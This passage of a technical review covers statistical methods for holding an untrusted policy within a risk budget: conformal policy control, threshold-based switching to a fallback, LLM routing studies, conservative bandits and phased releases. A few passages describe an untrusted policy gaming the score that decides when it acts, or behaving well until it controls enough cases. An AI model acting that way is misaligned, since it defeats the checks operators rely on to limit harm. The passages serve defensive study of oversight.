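Prinster and colleagues state that neither their result nor this one implies the other. Their search is at least as cautious, and stability under replacement is generally easier to satisfy than stability under removal.

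Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, make no assumption about stability and instead count the settings on the list. They return to a known example in which standard conformal risk control fails. The m bolder settings all have a true risk p above the budget, the safest setting has none, and the errors at different settings are independent. If q is the probability that a risky setting looks safe, the expected risk is

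p × (1 − (1 − q)^m).

With a 10% budget, p = 20% and 100 risky settings, the expected risk is about 17% with 50 calibration cases. With 200 cases, it is below 1%, because a risky setting then very rarely looks safe.

With m settings and n cases, the excess over the budget is provably at most a term that shrinks like √(log m/n), provided that the safest setting is within the budget. No better rate is possible for the standard rule without further assumptions. With 100 settings and a 0-or-1 loss, the bound on the excess is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 cases, 1.8 for 10,000 and 0.56 for 100,000. An operator can subtract this bound from the budget in advance to get a guarantee at the original level. But if the budget is 0.1%, the subtraction leaves nothing unless there are more than three million cases.

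### Experiments with large budgets

Prinster and colleagues report three main experiments. The first tested only the search from the safe end and did not combine two policies. It used GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. GPT-4o had split these answers into separate claims, which were then compared with reference answers. The method chose a confidence threshold, and the system deleted claims that fell below it. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false, which can rise if the system deletes true claims.

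That share, averaged over 25 random splits, stayed at or below the target at every level tested. The system kept at least as many true claims as two alternative methods did, and often many more. One alternative was more cautious because it sought a high-probability guarantee. The other replaced each loss with a pessimistic version that could only fall as the threshold rose.

The second experiment used conformal policy control in active learning, where a model chooses which records to learn from next. The datasets covered a robot arm, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. The trusted policy drew from the same safe region as the starting data, while the untrusted policy favoured the records the model was most uncertain about. The researchers marked records as likely to be unusable if they departed from the main pattern in the data, as uncertain records tend to do. With a budget of 20% per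 choice, the method kept the rate of unusable choices at that target while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than with the untrusted policy alone.

In the third experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial test that imitates the design of biological molecules. The trusted policy had learned from improvements found in an earlier search. In each later round, the researchers trained the model on feedback about its own proposals. Without conformal policy control, the share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80%. With it, the budget determined how high the share rose, and the sequences still improved. Budgets above 60% per proposal gave slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible ones.

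Another comparison used a standard optimization method on an artificial problem with a budget of 40%. The uncontrolled version exceeded that limit. The controlled version stayed well below it and found solutions that were about as good or better.

These budgets are far too large for a delivery robot. An infeasible sequence wastes one evaluation, so an operator can tolerate many of them, but a robot that collided in 20% of crossings would be useless. The policy-control experiments support the claim that the method can hold a violation rate near 20% or 40%, but they don't show that it can hold one near 1% or 0.1%, where violations are scarce and both the stability term and the allowance for an unseen case matter much more.

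### How many cases a small budget needs

Standard conformal risk control has to allow for a violation in the next task, even if none of the n past tasks contains one. With a 0-or-1 loss, the smallest budget it can certify is therefore 1/(n + 1). A budget of 0.1% per task needs at least 999 past tasks without a violation.

Conformal policy control needs more data because the imaginary case may have a large weight. If the effective cap is c and there are n past cases, all clean and with weights that average 1, the check requires c/(n + c) ≤ ε. So n must be at least c(1 − ε)/ε, which grows in proportion to the cap. The table compares these minimums with the number of clean cases needed for 95% confidence that a single policy, chosen in advance and tested directly, is within the budget.

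| Budget per task | Standard conformal risk control | Effective cap of 10 | 95% confidence in one policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 90 | 29 |
| 1% | 99 | 990 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 9,990 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 99,990 | 29,956 |

The minimums in the first two columns apply to a guarantee that holds only on average over possible sets of calibration data. A policy with a true risk of 3% would complete 99 tasks without a violation about 5% of the time, and an operator who saw only that clean set could not tell that the true risk was three times the budget. High-probability methods limit how often this can happen, but they need more data, and more still if the operator compares several candidates. With 23 candidates and the usual correction for multiple tests, the number of clean cases needed for 95% confidence in a 0.1% budget rises from 2,995 to 6,129.

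### Repeated cases count for less

All these numbers depend on the assumption that each past case adds new information. A robot that crosses the same quiet junction 1,000 times provides much less evidence than one that crosses 1,000 different junctions, because a danger absent the first time is likely to be absent the other 999 times too.

Lee and colleagues measured this effect in their maths data. Five versions of a language model produced 2,331 answers to 492 problems, an average of 4.74 per problem. Errors clustered by problem, with a correlation of 0.45 between answers to the same problem. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the 2,331 answers therefore estimate the overall error rate only about as precisely as 870 independent answers would.

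Counting each problem only once, instead of treating every answer as independent, multiplied the 95% upper bounds on the error rates of 11 decision rules by 1.26 to 2.58. For one rule, which gave an answer only if three fresh attempts at the problem all agreed with it, the bound rose from 0.47% to 1.20%. Another rule stopped after two agreements or three disagreements, and PriceCheck had selected it on seven of 15 splits for a target of 1.5%. Its bound rose from 0.91% to 1.64%, which is above the target. Its measured error rate was about 0.5%, so it may well meet the target, but the evidence for that is weaker than the 0.91% bound suggested.

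### Averages, changing conditions and unknown probabilities

Conformal policy control guarantees only that the average risk across situations stays within the budget. A robot could meet a 1% budget with a risk of 0.5% in most deliveries and 10.5% in the hardest 5%. Prinster and colleagues consider an average suitable for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less useful for judging one action in one situation. Guarantees for particular situations need further assumptions or more cautious limits.

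The guarantee also holds only if the robot keeps facing the same kinds of situations. Importance weighting corrects for the change in the robot's behaviour, which the operator can calculate, but not for a change in the world. If conditions drift, the operator may have to collect new data and set β again. Prinster and colleagues suggest statistical monitoring to detect when that is necessary.

The operator must be able to calculate the probability of each logged action under both policies. Estimates can replace the exact values, but errors in them invalidate the guarantee. The trusted policy must also vary its behaviour, because no value of β allows an action that it never takes, and its logs contain no evidence about such actions.

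## When is it better to switch case by case?

Switching case by case is better than choosing at random when some cases are much riskier than others and a score can identify the riskier ones before the system acts. The untrusted policy can then handle far more cases at the same total risk. If the score doesn't predict risk, switching does no better than choosing at random, and it can do much worse if the untrusted policy can influence the score.

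A coin flip wastes budget because it gives the untrusted policy the same share of harmless and dangerous cases. Suppose the delivery robot makes five kinds of delivery, with these made-up risks:

| Delivery | Share of deliveries | Fast controller's risk | Slow controller's risk | Risk the fallback removes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Park path | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Quiet street | 35% | 1% | 0% | 1 point |
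| Icy pavement | 5% | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
| Busy street | 20% | 4% | 0% | 4 points |
| Roadworks | 10% | 36% | 0% | 36 points |

As in the coin-flip example, the average risk per delivery is 5% for the fast controller and 0.1% for the slow one, so with a budget of 1%, the fast controller can again be assigned about 18% of deliveries by coin flip. The slow controller then makes 82% of the park deliveries, where it is no safer than the fast one. The fast controller makes 18% of the deliveries through roadworks, which account for nearly three-quarters of the risk it adds.

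### The threshold rule

Joshi and colleagues' alternative, risk-controlled post-processing, starts from an existing policy whose risk may be too high and changes as few of its decisions as possible to bring the risk within the budget. Here, the existing policy is π1 and the fallback is π0.

Let g1(x) and g0(x) be the probabilities that the untrusted policy and the fallback commit a violation in case x. The risk that the fallback removes is

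Δ(x) = g1(x) − g0(x).

If the fallback handled every case, the risk would be r0, which leaves ε − r0 to spend. Each case given to the untrusted policy costs Δ(x). The operator wants to choose the largest possible set of cases S for the untrusted policy:

maximize P(X ∈ S), subject to E[Δ(X) × 1{X ∈ S}] ≤ ε − r0.

The best plan uses the untrusted policy where Δ(x) is below a threshold τ and the fallback where it is above. Suppose a plan instead gave the untrusted policy a case with a high Δ and gave the fallback an equally common case with a low Δ. Swapping the two would keep the untrusted policy's share of cases the same and free some of the risk budget.

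In the example, 0.9 percentage points of risk are available. Park paths use none of this, quiet streets use 0.35 points and icy pavements use 0.15. The remaining 0.4 points cover half of the busy streets.

| Delivery | Fast controller's share, switching | Added risk (points) | Fast controller's share, coin flip | Added risk (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Park path | 100% | 0 | 18% | 0 |
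| Quiet street | 100% | 0.35 | 18% | 0.06 |
| Icy pavement | 100% | 0.15 | 18% | 0.03 |
| Busy street | 50% | 0.40 | 18% | 0.15 |
| Roadworks | 0% | 0 | 18% | 0.66 |
| All deliveries | 80% | 0.90 | 18% | 0.90 |

At the same total risk, the fast controller makes 80% of deliveries instead of 18%. If all deliveries are equally long, the average time falls by 40% instead of 9%. If the fast controller saves more time on some deliveries than on others, the operator should rank them by risk removed per minute saved.

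The robot still needs to flip a coin for the busy streets, because the budget runs out partway through them. Without the coin, the operator would have to choose whole types of delivery that fit the budget, which is a knapsack problem. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) proves that a closely related task, deciding which cases to send to a human expert under a limit, is NP-hard for this reason. Joshi and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that no single situation has positive probability, so any group of cases can be divided.

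### Why the riskiest cases may not switch first

The rule lets the fast controller handle all the ice, even though it is riskier there than on busy streets, because the slow controller also fails on ice and switching removes less risk there. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) proves that the best rule for a pair of classifiers similarly compares their chances of being correct, so the first classifier's confidence is not enough by itself.

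In practice, the cases a weak model handles worst are not always the ones where switching helps most. *RouteLMT* (2026) studied translation with a small and a large model. Even a perfect measure of the small model's quality had a rank correlation of only 0.67 with the gain from switching, and choosing by quality gave worse results than choosing by gain. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested having a strong language model take over one-fifth of the questions from a weak one. Overall accuracy was 6.3 percentage points higher when the strong model took the second-hardest fifth than when it took the hardest, because both models usually fail the hardest questions.

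The rule can therefore use the untrusted policy for cases that both policies handle badly. Wang and colleagues object that users would want the stronger model to attempt the hardest questions anyway. For a robot on ice, a better answer may be a third option safer than either controller, such as cancelling the delivery.

### Setting the threshold from data

Nobody knows the true Δ(x), so Joshi and colleagues estimate it and then use calibration data to set the threshold.

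1. On training data, fit models that predict the probability of a violation under each policy. The score is the difference between the two predictions, or zero if the difference is negative.
2. On separate calibration data, try each observed score as a threshold, along with one value that switches every case and one that switches none. For each past case, count the untrusted policy's loss if the score is below the threshold and the fallback's loss otherwise.
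3. Choose the highest threshold that passes the same check as in conformal risk control. If none passes, use the fallback everywhere.

For the second step, the operator needs to know the loss each policy would have had in every past case. This is easy for an X-ray with a known diagnosis, because the operator can look up the harm of any treatment. It is harder for a robot, because if the slow controller waited at a kerb, the log doesn't show whether the fast one would have hit something. The operator would then need a simulator or the importance weights described earlier.

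The method has an exact guarantee if the fallback is exact-safe, meaning it never commits a violation. Raising the threshold can then only add violations, so the proof of conformal risk control applies and the expected risk is at most ε. The guarantee requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, but it holds for any score. Whether a fallback is exact-safe depends on the definition of a violation. Stopping at the kerb might qualify if only collisions count as violations, but not if blocking a wheelchair does too.

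If the fallback sometimes fails, a higher threshold can remove violations as well as add them. Joshi and colleagues prove that the expected risk then exceeds the budget by at most a constant times (log n)/n, under these conditions:

- The cases are independent draws from one distribution, and no two have the same score.
- The fallback's risk is below the budget and the untrusted policy's risk is above it, both by a fixed margin.
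- Among cases with any given positive score, switching removes violations on average, by at least an amount that grows with the score.

The proof builds on the stability argument of Angelopoulos. Under the third condition, violations build up steadily as the threshold rises, so the total passes the budget within a short stretch of the list of cases ranked by score. Removing one case therefore cannot move the threshold far. The expected length of that stretch grows only with log n.

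The constant is large, however. Suppose that, outside the lowest-scoring cases, switching prevents a violation one time in five. With 5,000 calibration cases, the proof's constants allow an excess of more than 100 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing. With a million cases, the allowed excess is still more than one point. The theorem shows how quickly the excess shrinks as the sample grows, but the evidence that it is small at realistic sample sizes comes from experiments.

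Both guarantees, like that of conformal policy control, limit only the average risk. In the example, the fast controller's risk on busy streets is 4%, four times the budget. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong. Its error rate on the accepted questions is 20%, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the system's total risk. Because only one model answers each question, the models' contributions add up exactly to the total. An operator with three or more policies in sequence can therefore divide the budget among them and check each one on separate data.

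### Tests on chest X-rays

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses: normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity. The system chose among no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing. Losses ranged from 0 for the right choice to 10 for doing nothing about pneumonia or COVID-19. The untrusted policy was a cautious decision rule based on a neural network's predictions. The results are averages over 20 random splits of the data.

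In one test, a violation was a loss of at least 7. Additional testing never produces a loss above 6, so it was a fallback that could not cause a violation. The untrusted policy had a 4% risk of violation per patient, and the budget was 2%. Switching 6% of patients to additional testing reduced the risk to 2%. This raised the mean loss from 0.53 to 0.63, whereas testing everyone would have raised it to 3.42.

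The researchers then lowered the cutoff, so that no action was exact-safe. The fallback became whichever action had the lowest estimated probability of a violation. Both switching and random mixing met the budget of 10% per patient to within rounding.

| Smallest loss that counts as a violation | Decisions changed, switching | Decisions changed, random mix | Mean loss, switching | Mean loss, random mix | Mean loss, fallback alone |
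| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 9% | 22% | 0.81 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 11% | 22% | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 16% | 19% | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

At a cutoff of 4, the untrusted policy's risk was 18% and the fallback's was 6%. The random mix had to use the fallback for about two-thirds of patients, but this changed only 22% of decisions because the two policies often agree. Switching case by case changed 9% of decisions and had a lower mean loss than either policy alone.

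The advantage shrinks as the cutoff falls. At a cutoff of 2, the fallback alone has lower risk and lower mean loss than the switching policy. Switching makes sense there only if the operator has a separate reason to keep the existing policy's decisions, for example because doctors already know and trust them. In a simplified version with two actions, the advantage nearly disappeared, with 3% of decisions changed instead of 4%.

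### Tests on language models

The same team tried the method on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. The untrusted policy was Qwen3-4B, a small language model that answered directly. The fallback was Qwen3-32B, a larger one that reasoned at length before answering. A wrong answer counted as a violation, and the score came from the internal activations of both models.

| Error budget per question | Sent to large model, switching | Sent to large model, random mix | Computation saved by switching |
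| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 78% | 91% | 12% |
| 30% | 48% | 63% | 19% |
| 35% | 25% | 36% | 18% |

The large model was wrong on 23.4% of questions, so no threshold could have met a budget of 20%. It was also far from exact-safe, and the researchers did not check whether the conditions for the weaker guarantee held. With an even smaller untrusted model, the savings ranged from 6% at a budget of 25% to 23% at a budget of 50%.

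Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, used a simpler score, the gap between a cheap model's confidence in its first and second choices. When the gap was small, the question went to a stronger model. They calibrated the threshold on 400 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The budget limited how much accuracy the system could lose compared with always using the stronger model. At budgets of 5% to 20%, switching was 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points more accurate than a random mix of the same cost. At 25%, it was 1.1 points less accurate.

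The other test, which is closer to a safety problem, used 3,552 pairs of replies in which the more helpful reply was also the more harmful one. Switching gave more helpful replies than a random mix at the same level of harm, and average harm stayed within every budget tested. But the fallback used human labels to choose the less harmful reply every time. A deployed system would not have these labels, so the test only shows how well switching works with a perfect fallback.

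### When the score is weak

If the score is unrelated to risk, the cases above any threshold are a random sample. Switching by score then does no better than a coin flip, and the fast controller in the delivery example goes back to handling 18% of deliveries. A score that ranks the cases backwards is worse, because the fast controller would start with the roadworks and use up the budget after 2.5% of deliveries.

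With an exact-safe fallback, a bad score makes the system less useful but not less safe, because calibration counts actual violations. With an imperfect fallback, a bad score also breaks the third condition of the weaker guarantee.

Good scores are hard to find for language models. Wang and colleagues tested six commercial routers, services that choose a model for each question, in 14 configurations. None was more accurate than a random mix of two well-chosen models at the same cost, and the worst was 10.5 percentage points less accurate. The routers' choice of model had little to do with how hard the question was. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) found that several recent methods, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 methods on five benchmarks and found that the best ones level off at similar accuracy, far below that of a router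 that picks a correct model whenever there is one. These methods learn which model is better in general, but not which will be right on a particular question.

These results are consistent with the savings on MMLU-Pro, where the score was trained on questions from the same benchmark and the two models differed greatly. Wang and colleagues found difficulty much harder to predict on unfamiliar kinds of question. Their router chose by difficulty but was no more accurate than picking a model by coin flip, partly because its cheap model was only 1.6 points less accurate than its expensive one. An operator can check for this problem by comparing the switch with a random mix on held-out cases before relying on it.

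### When the untrusted policy can influence the score

Calibration assumes that a score will still mean what it did in the past data. Suppose the score relies on the fast controller's confidence, and further training for speed after calibration teaches the controller to report high confidence at roadworks. Deliveries through roadworks now score below the threshold, so the fast controller makes all of them, and the total risk rises from 1% to 4.6% per delivery. The threshold would have been stricter if the calibration data had included this false confidence.

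Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, measured a similar effect in a spam filter. The filter gave each email a set of possible labels, calibrated to include the right one 90% of the time. When simulated spammers changed their emails to remove "spam" from the set, the sets included the right label only 15% of the time. Calibrating against the most damaging change expected for each email raised this to 91%. But the sets grew by about one label on average, and there were only two labels, so the filter often could not tell spam from ordinary mail. The protection also depends on anticipating how much effort the spammers will make.

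The choice of policy can also be influenced unintentionally. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) reports that small additions to a question's wording can change which model a router picks. A score based on the situation, such as traffic density from a separate sensor, is harder for the untrusted policy to affect than one based on its own confidence or explanations.

The threshold itself can also change behaviour, as when loan applicants adapt to a bank's approval rule. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, start with a threshold that is completely safe and loosen it in steps, collecting new data after each one. A step is allowed only if

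measured risk + statistical margin + guard × step size ≤ ε.

The guard must be at least as large as the fastest rate at which losses can shift as the threshold moves. If it is, with a chosen probability, such as 90%, every threshold along the way is within the budget. The method stayed within a 30% budget in simulations of credit approval with 2,000 applicants per step.

The operator usually has to guess the guard, and the proof assumes that small changes in the threshold cause only small changes in behaviour. An untrusted policy that behaved well until it controlled enough cases, then changed abruptly, would violate that assumption. A coin flip with the pessimistic weight ε − r0 gives the untrusted policy less than 1% of deliveries in the example, but manipulating a score cannot increase that share.

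## How can a risk budget be spent over time?

A system that learns while it acts can give the untrusted policy a small share of the work at first and a larger share as it gathers evidence about that policy. The guarantee depends on the limit the operator sets. Some methods stop total reward from falling too far behind the trusted policy's, some keep the expected harm of every task within a limit, and others limit the chance that total losses exceed a fixed amount.

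### Earning room to explore

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees only that action's reward. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a company whose website brings in steady revenue. The manager wants to try other designs but can't afford to fall more than 10% behind the current design's revenue at any time. Standard learning algorithms may break this limit because they experiment heavily at the start.

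Let μ0 be the expected reward of the current design, called the baseline, and let μ(i) be the expected reward of the action in play i. The limit is

μ(1) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α)μ0t, for every t.

The left side minus the right side is the learner's room to explore. Each baseline play adds αμ0, and each play that earns nothing uses up (1 − α)μ0. With μ0 = 0.5 and α = 10%, these amounts are 0.05 and 0.45. So 100 baseline plays build up 5 units of room, enough for 11 plays that earn nothing. After those 111 plays the total reward is 50, and the limit requires at least 49.95. An action with an expected reward of 0.4 uses up only 0.05, the amount that one baseline play adds, and any action that earns more than 0.45 adds room.

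The learner doesn't know the true rewards, so the algorithm, Conservative UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), works with ranges:

1. For each action, calculate an upper and a lower limit on its expected reward from the results so far.
2. Propose the action with the highest upper limit, which is either a good action or one the learner has rarely tried.
3. Calculate the room that would remain, using the lower limits for the proposed action and all earlier experiments.
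4. If the result is not negative, take the proposed action. Otherwise, play the baseline.

An untried action has a lower limit of zero, so in the example the learner has to play the baseline nine times before its first experiment.

This caution adds regret, which is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. Over n plays with K alternatives, ordinary UCB has regret of order √(Kn), ignoring logarithmic factors. Conservative UCB adds a term of order K/(αμ0), so halving α doubles the added term. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid an added term of this size in the worst case, even if the limit applies only at the end of the run. They also consider a simpler plan, in which the learner plays the baseline until its budget can cover the worst losses expected from ordinary UCB. That plan multiplies the regret bound by about 1/(αμ0), which is 20 in the example.

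In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues extend the method to actions described by features, such as advertisements matched to users, so trying one action also gives information about similar ones. They prove that the number of baseline plays stays below a fixed limit, however long the run, but that limit can be very large. With four features, a baseline reward of 0.5, a best reward of 0.6, α = 10%, a 1% chance of error and the remaining constants set to 1, the limit is about 100 million.

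Their simulations were much more encouraging. With 100 actions and four features, the method's average regret was approaching the unconstrained learner's within 40,000 plays. The method never broke the limit in the first 1,000 plays, while the unconstrained learner often did. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2022) proves a similar result for a learner that knows only how likely each situation is. This uncertainty adds another constant to the regret.

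### From reward to risk

An operator can turn this limit on reward into a limit on risk by defining the reward as 1 minus the loss. If the trusted policy's risk is 0.1% per task and the budget is 1%, then α is about 0.9%. Each trusted task adds 0.009 units of room, and an untrusted task that is sure to fail uses up 0.99. So 110 trusted tasks make room for one such untrusted task, which gives the untrusted policy 0.9% of the work. The pessimistic coin flip gives it the same share, but here the share can grow as the evidence improves.

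The disadvantage is that unused risk budget accumulates. After 100,000 trusted deliveries, the operator could run a policy that fails 909 times in a row without exceeding the limit. This flexibility is useful for a company averaging out its revenue, but it allows a delivery robot to have a run of collisions after a long safe record.

### Why early algorithms wait too long

*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) found that the early algorithms often stay with the baseline far longer than the limit requires. The paper compared Conservative UCB with an idealized version that checks the limit using the true rewards. The idealized version had almost the same regret as an unconstrained learner, so most of Conservative UCB's extra regret came from uncertainty about the rewards.

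That uncertainty shrinks slowly under Wu and colleagues' lower limits. With four alternatives, a noise standard deviation of 1, a 1% chance of error and the simpler of their two formulas, an action that has averaged 0.6 over 100 plays still has a lower limit of zero. It needs about 2,700 plays before its lower limit passes 0.45 and it stops using up room.

The 2020 paper makes two changes. First, its algorithm adds up the rewards the learner actually received and subtracts a single allowance for luck, instead of a separate allowance for each action. If the learner has played each of the four alternatives 1,000 times, the separate allowances add up to about 920 units of reward, while the single one is about 440. Second, it considers every action that passes the check, whereas the early algorithms return to the baseline if their first choice fails, even when another promising action would be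 safe.

The team tested these changes on 70 random problems with ten actions, α = 5% and a million plays, and reported results for the problem where the improved algorithm had the smallest advantage. There, the first change reduced regret by 43%, the second by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%.

Regret falls further if the operator checks the total only at set times. The learner can then let the total drop below the limit between checks, as long as switching to the baseline would bring it back up by the next one. With a check after 1,000 plays and the values from the first example, the learner could earn nothing in the first 100 plays, switch to the baseline, and still reach the required 450. Checking only at set times is suitable for losses that later income can make up for, but not for injuries.

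### When actions change later situations

Unlike actions in a bandit problem, a robot's actions affect the choices that follow. For example, if the fast controller drains the battery before handing over, the slow one may do worse than it has in the past. Returning to the trusted policy may therefore not restore any room in the risk budget for a while.

The same team takes up this problem in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020). The check now has to cover whole policies and the situations they lead to. The paper considers several ways to define the limit:

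- Comparing the policies' long-run averages ignores what happens before each policy settles down.
- Comparing the rewards actually received is too strict, because even the best policy can have bad luck.
- Averaging over everything the learner might have done requires many runs, and the learner has only one.

The team decides to constrain the expected total reward of the policies the learner actually chose. At every step, this total must be at least (1 − α) times what the baseline would have earned since the start.

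To check a new policy, the algorithm builds a set of models consistent with the data and calculates the lowest reward the policy could earn under any of them. It also subtracts an allowance for the state in which each policy takes over. For the baseline in the paper's stock-ordering test, the long-run reward is 0.565 per step and the allowance is 0.651, so 100 steps earn between about 55.8 and 57.2. The check also requires a limit on how long the new policy might run, so the algorithm lets each policy run for at most one step longer than the one before.

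According to the proof, the number of baseline steps can grow with the square root of the length of the run, whereas in the bandit problem it stays nearly constant. If every task has a fixed length and starts from the same state, the number grows only logarithmically. In the stock-ordering test, the algorithm stayed within the limit throughout the first 15,000 steps at every α tested. An unconstrained learner often broke the limit, especially when α was small.

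The proof for continuous operation assumes that, under any policy, the system can eventually get from any state to any other. The theorem therefore does not cover irreversible accidents, such as a robot ending up at the bottom of a canal.

The method also needs a model of the environment, which is hard to learn for a large or continuous problem. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with importance weighting. It estimates a new policy's reward from runs of earlier policies, caps the largest weights and subtracts a margin for error. The regret from playing the baseline then grows only logarithmically with the number of tasks. However, the policies must be similar enough to keep the weights manageable, which is hard to achieve in long tasks.

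### Keeping every task within the limit

If good results cannot make up for harm, the operator needs a limit on each task. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), the learner starts with a strictly feasible policy, one whose expected harm is below the limit by some margin. It then uses optimistic estimates of reward, so that it tries unfamiliar actions, and pessimistic estimates of harm.

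The learner uses only the trusted policy until its pessimistic estimate of that policy's risk falls below the midpoint between r0 and ε. After that, it may choose any policy whose pessimistic risk estimate is at most ε. With a chosen probability, such as 99%, no policy with an expected risk above ε ever runs.

This is called "zero constraint violation", but accidents can still happen. With a budget of 1% per task, a million tasks could include 10,000 collisions.

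The first phase can be very long when the budget is small. Suppose each task is a single choice between two actions, the run has 10 million tasks, and the trusted policy's risk is 0.1%. With a budget of 1%, the paper's formulas require the learner to use the trusted policy for about 4.8 million tasks before it may try anything else. With a budget of 20% and a trusted policy that never fails, they require about 9,700.

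The regret bound grows with the square root of the number of tasks and is inversely proportional to the margin ε − r0. If the learner knows that a strictly feasible policy exists but not which one it is, another algorithm in the paper keeps the total excess over the limit below a constant instead of at zero.

### A weight that grows with the evidence

In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) let the learned policy act from the first task. Before each task, the system flips a weighted coin to choose between the learned policy and a known strictly feasible one. The harm from each action must follow a fixed distribution, but an adversary may choose how performance changes from task to task.

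Let u be a pessimistic estimate of the learned policy's risk. Putting u in place of the untrusted policy's true risk in the formula for one coin flip per task gives the largest weight that is sure to keep the mix within the budget:

λ = (ε − r0)/(u − r0),

or 1 if u is already within the budget. Before there are any data, u is the largest possible risk. As the system learns more about the learned policy's actions, u falls and λ rises.

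The table applies the paper's error margin to the two-action example, again with 10 million tasks, a trusted risk of 0.1% and a budget of 1%. It assumes an error setting of 1% and a learned policy that violates the limit in 0.2% of its tasks.

| Total tasks so far | Learned policy's tasks | Pessimistic risk u | Weight λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 11,000 | 100 | 93% | 1% |
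| 56,000 | 1,000 | 29% | 3% |
| 197,000 | 10,000 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 650,000 | 100,000 | 3.1% | 30% |
| 2.2 million | 1 million | 1.1% | 88% |

The learned policy has full control after about 2.5 million tasks. Progress is slow at first because the small weight limits how much the system can learn. Real tasks would take much longer because the method would have to estimate the harm of every action in every state and how often the learned policy reaches each state.

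The regret under this guarantee depends on the trusted policy's margin, ε − r0. It grows with the square root of the number of tasks, multiplied by 1/(ε − r0)² when the margin is below 1. With a margin of 0.9 percentage points, that factor is about 12,300. Stradi and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with comparably small violations must sometimes have regret that grows at least in proportion to 1/(ε − r0), which is about 111 here. Their results do not determine where the best algorithm lies between these two factors.

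A very safe trusted policy is valuable even if it accomplishes little, because it leaves more of the budget for learning. Stradi and colleagues note that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that never breaks the limit. They also cite a 2022 proof that, without a known safe policy, no learner can stay within the limit from the start and also shrink its average regret to zero.

### Automated phased release

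Software companies often release a new feature to a small share of users and raise the share in stages. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents a method for choosing the shares automatically. The operator sets a total loss budget B and a tolerance δ. The method raises the share as fast as it can while keeping the probability of losing B or more, called the risk of ruin, at or below δ. It measures losses relative to the old version, so gains in one stage offset losses in another.

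The method splits the tolerance into a part Δ_t for each stage. Given that the budget has survived so far, the probability of exhausting it in stage t must be at most Δ_t. The probability that it survives every stage is then at least the product of the terms 1 − Δ_t, so the operator needs

(1 − Δ_1)(1 − Δ_2)…(1 − Δ_T) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 5% and ten equal stages, each stage gets about 0.51%. If the number of stages is unknown, the tolerance for stage t can shrink in proportion to 1/t². The first three stages then get about 3.1%, 0.8% and 0.3%, and the total stays within 5% however many stages follow.

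The operator can also hold back part of the loss budget. In one simulation with a budget of 500, only 400 was available for the first five stages. This helped when a feature started out harmful and improved later, because more of the budget was left when the feature became useful.

The method sets the share by estimating the average effect per user and the uncertainty in that estimate, then solving a quadratic equation for the largest group that keeps the risk of ruin within Δ_t. With the paper's simulation settings (500 users per stage, ten stages, a budget of 500 and δ = 5%), the first group has 13 users. If these users do one unit better than the others on average, the next group has the maximum of 250. If they do one unit worse, the next group still has about 140.

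The group grows even after bad results because those results make the size of the loss more certain, and most of the budget remains. The method is designed to reach a large group quickly without ruin, and it will spend money even on a feature that is probably harmful. An operator who also wants to limit harm would need a separate stopping rule.

Li and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations for each of several kinds of outcome. For normally distributed, correlated, yes-or-no and heavy-tailed outcomes, the risk of ruin was about 1.2%, below the tolerance of 5%. When the feature became more harmful at every stage, the risk exceeded the tolerance because the method predicted each stage's losses from earlier, milder ones. An untrusted policy that behaved well only while its share was small would cause the same problem.

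The researchers also used statistics from a six-stage release at LinkedIn, though they had to simulate the individual users for privacy reasons. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen their schedule without an explicit budget, and it roughly matched the one the method produced when it reserved part of the budget for later stages. This match suggests the method's schedules are realistic, but it doesn't test whether the method prevents ruin in practice.

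The guarantee also assumes that one user's outcome doesn't affect another's. A fault that disables every robot on the same day could exhaust the budget before the next stage begins.

### What each limit allows

| | Conservative exploration | Zero-violation learning | Phased release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it limits | Total expected reward lost relative to the baseline | Expected harm in each task | Probability that total extra loss reaches B |
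| Can earlier good results pay for later harm? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can the permitted harm grow with the number of tasks? | Yes | Yes | No, except with probability δ |
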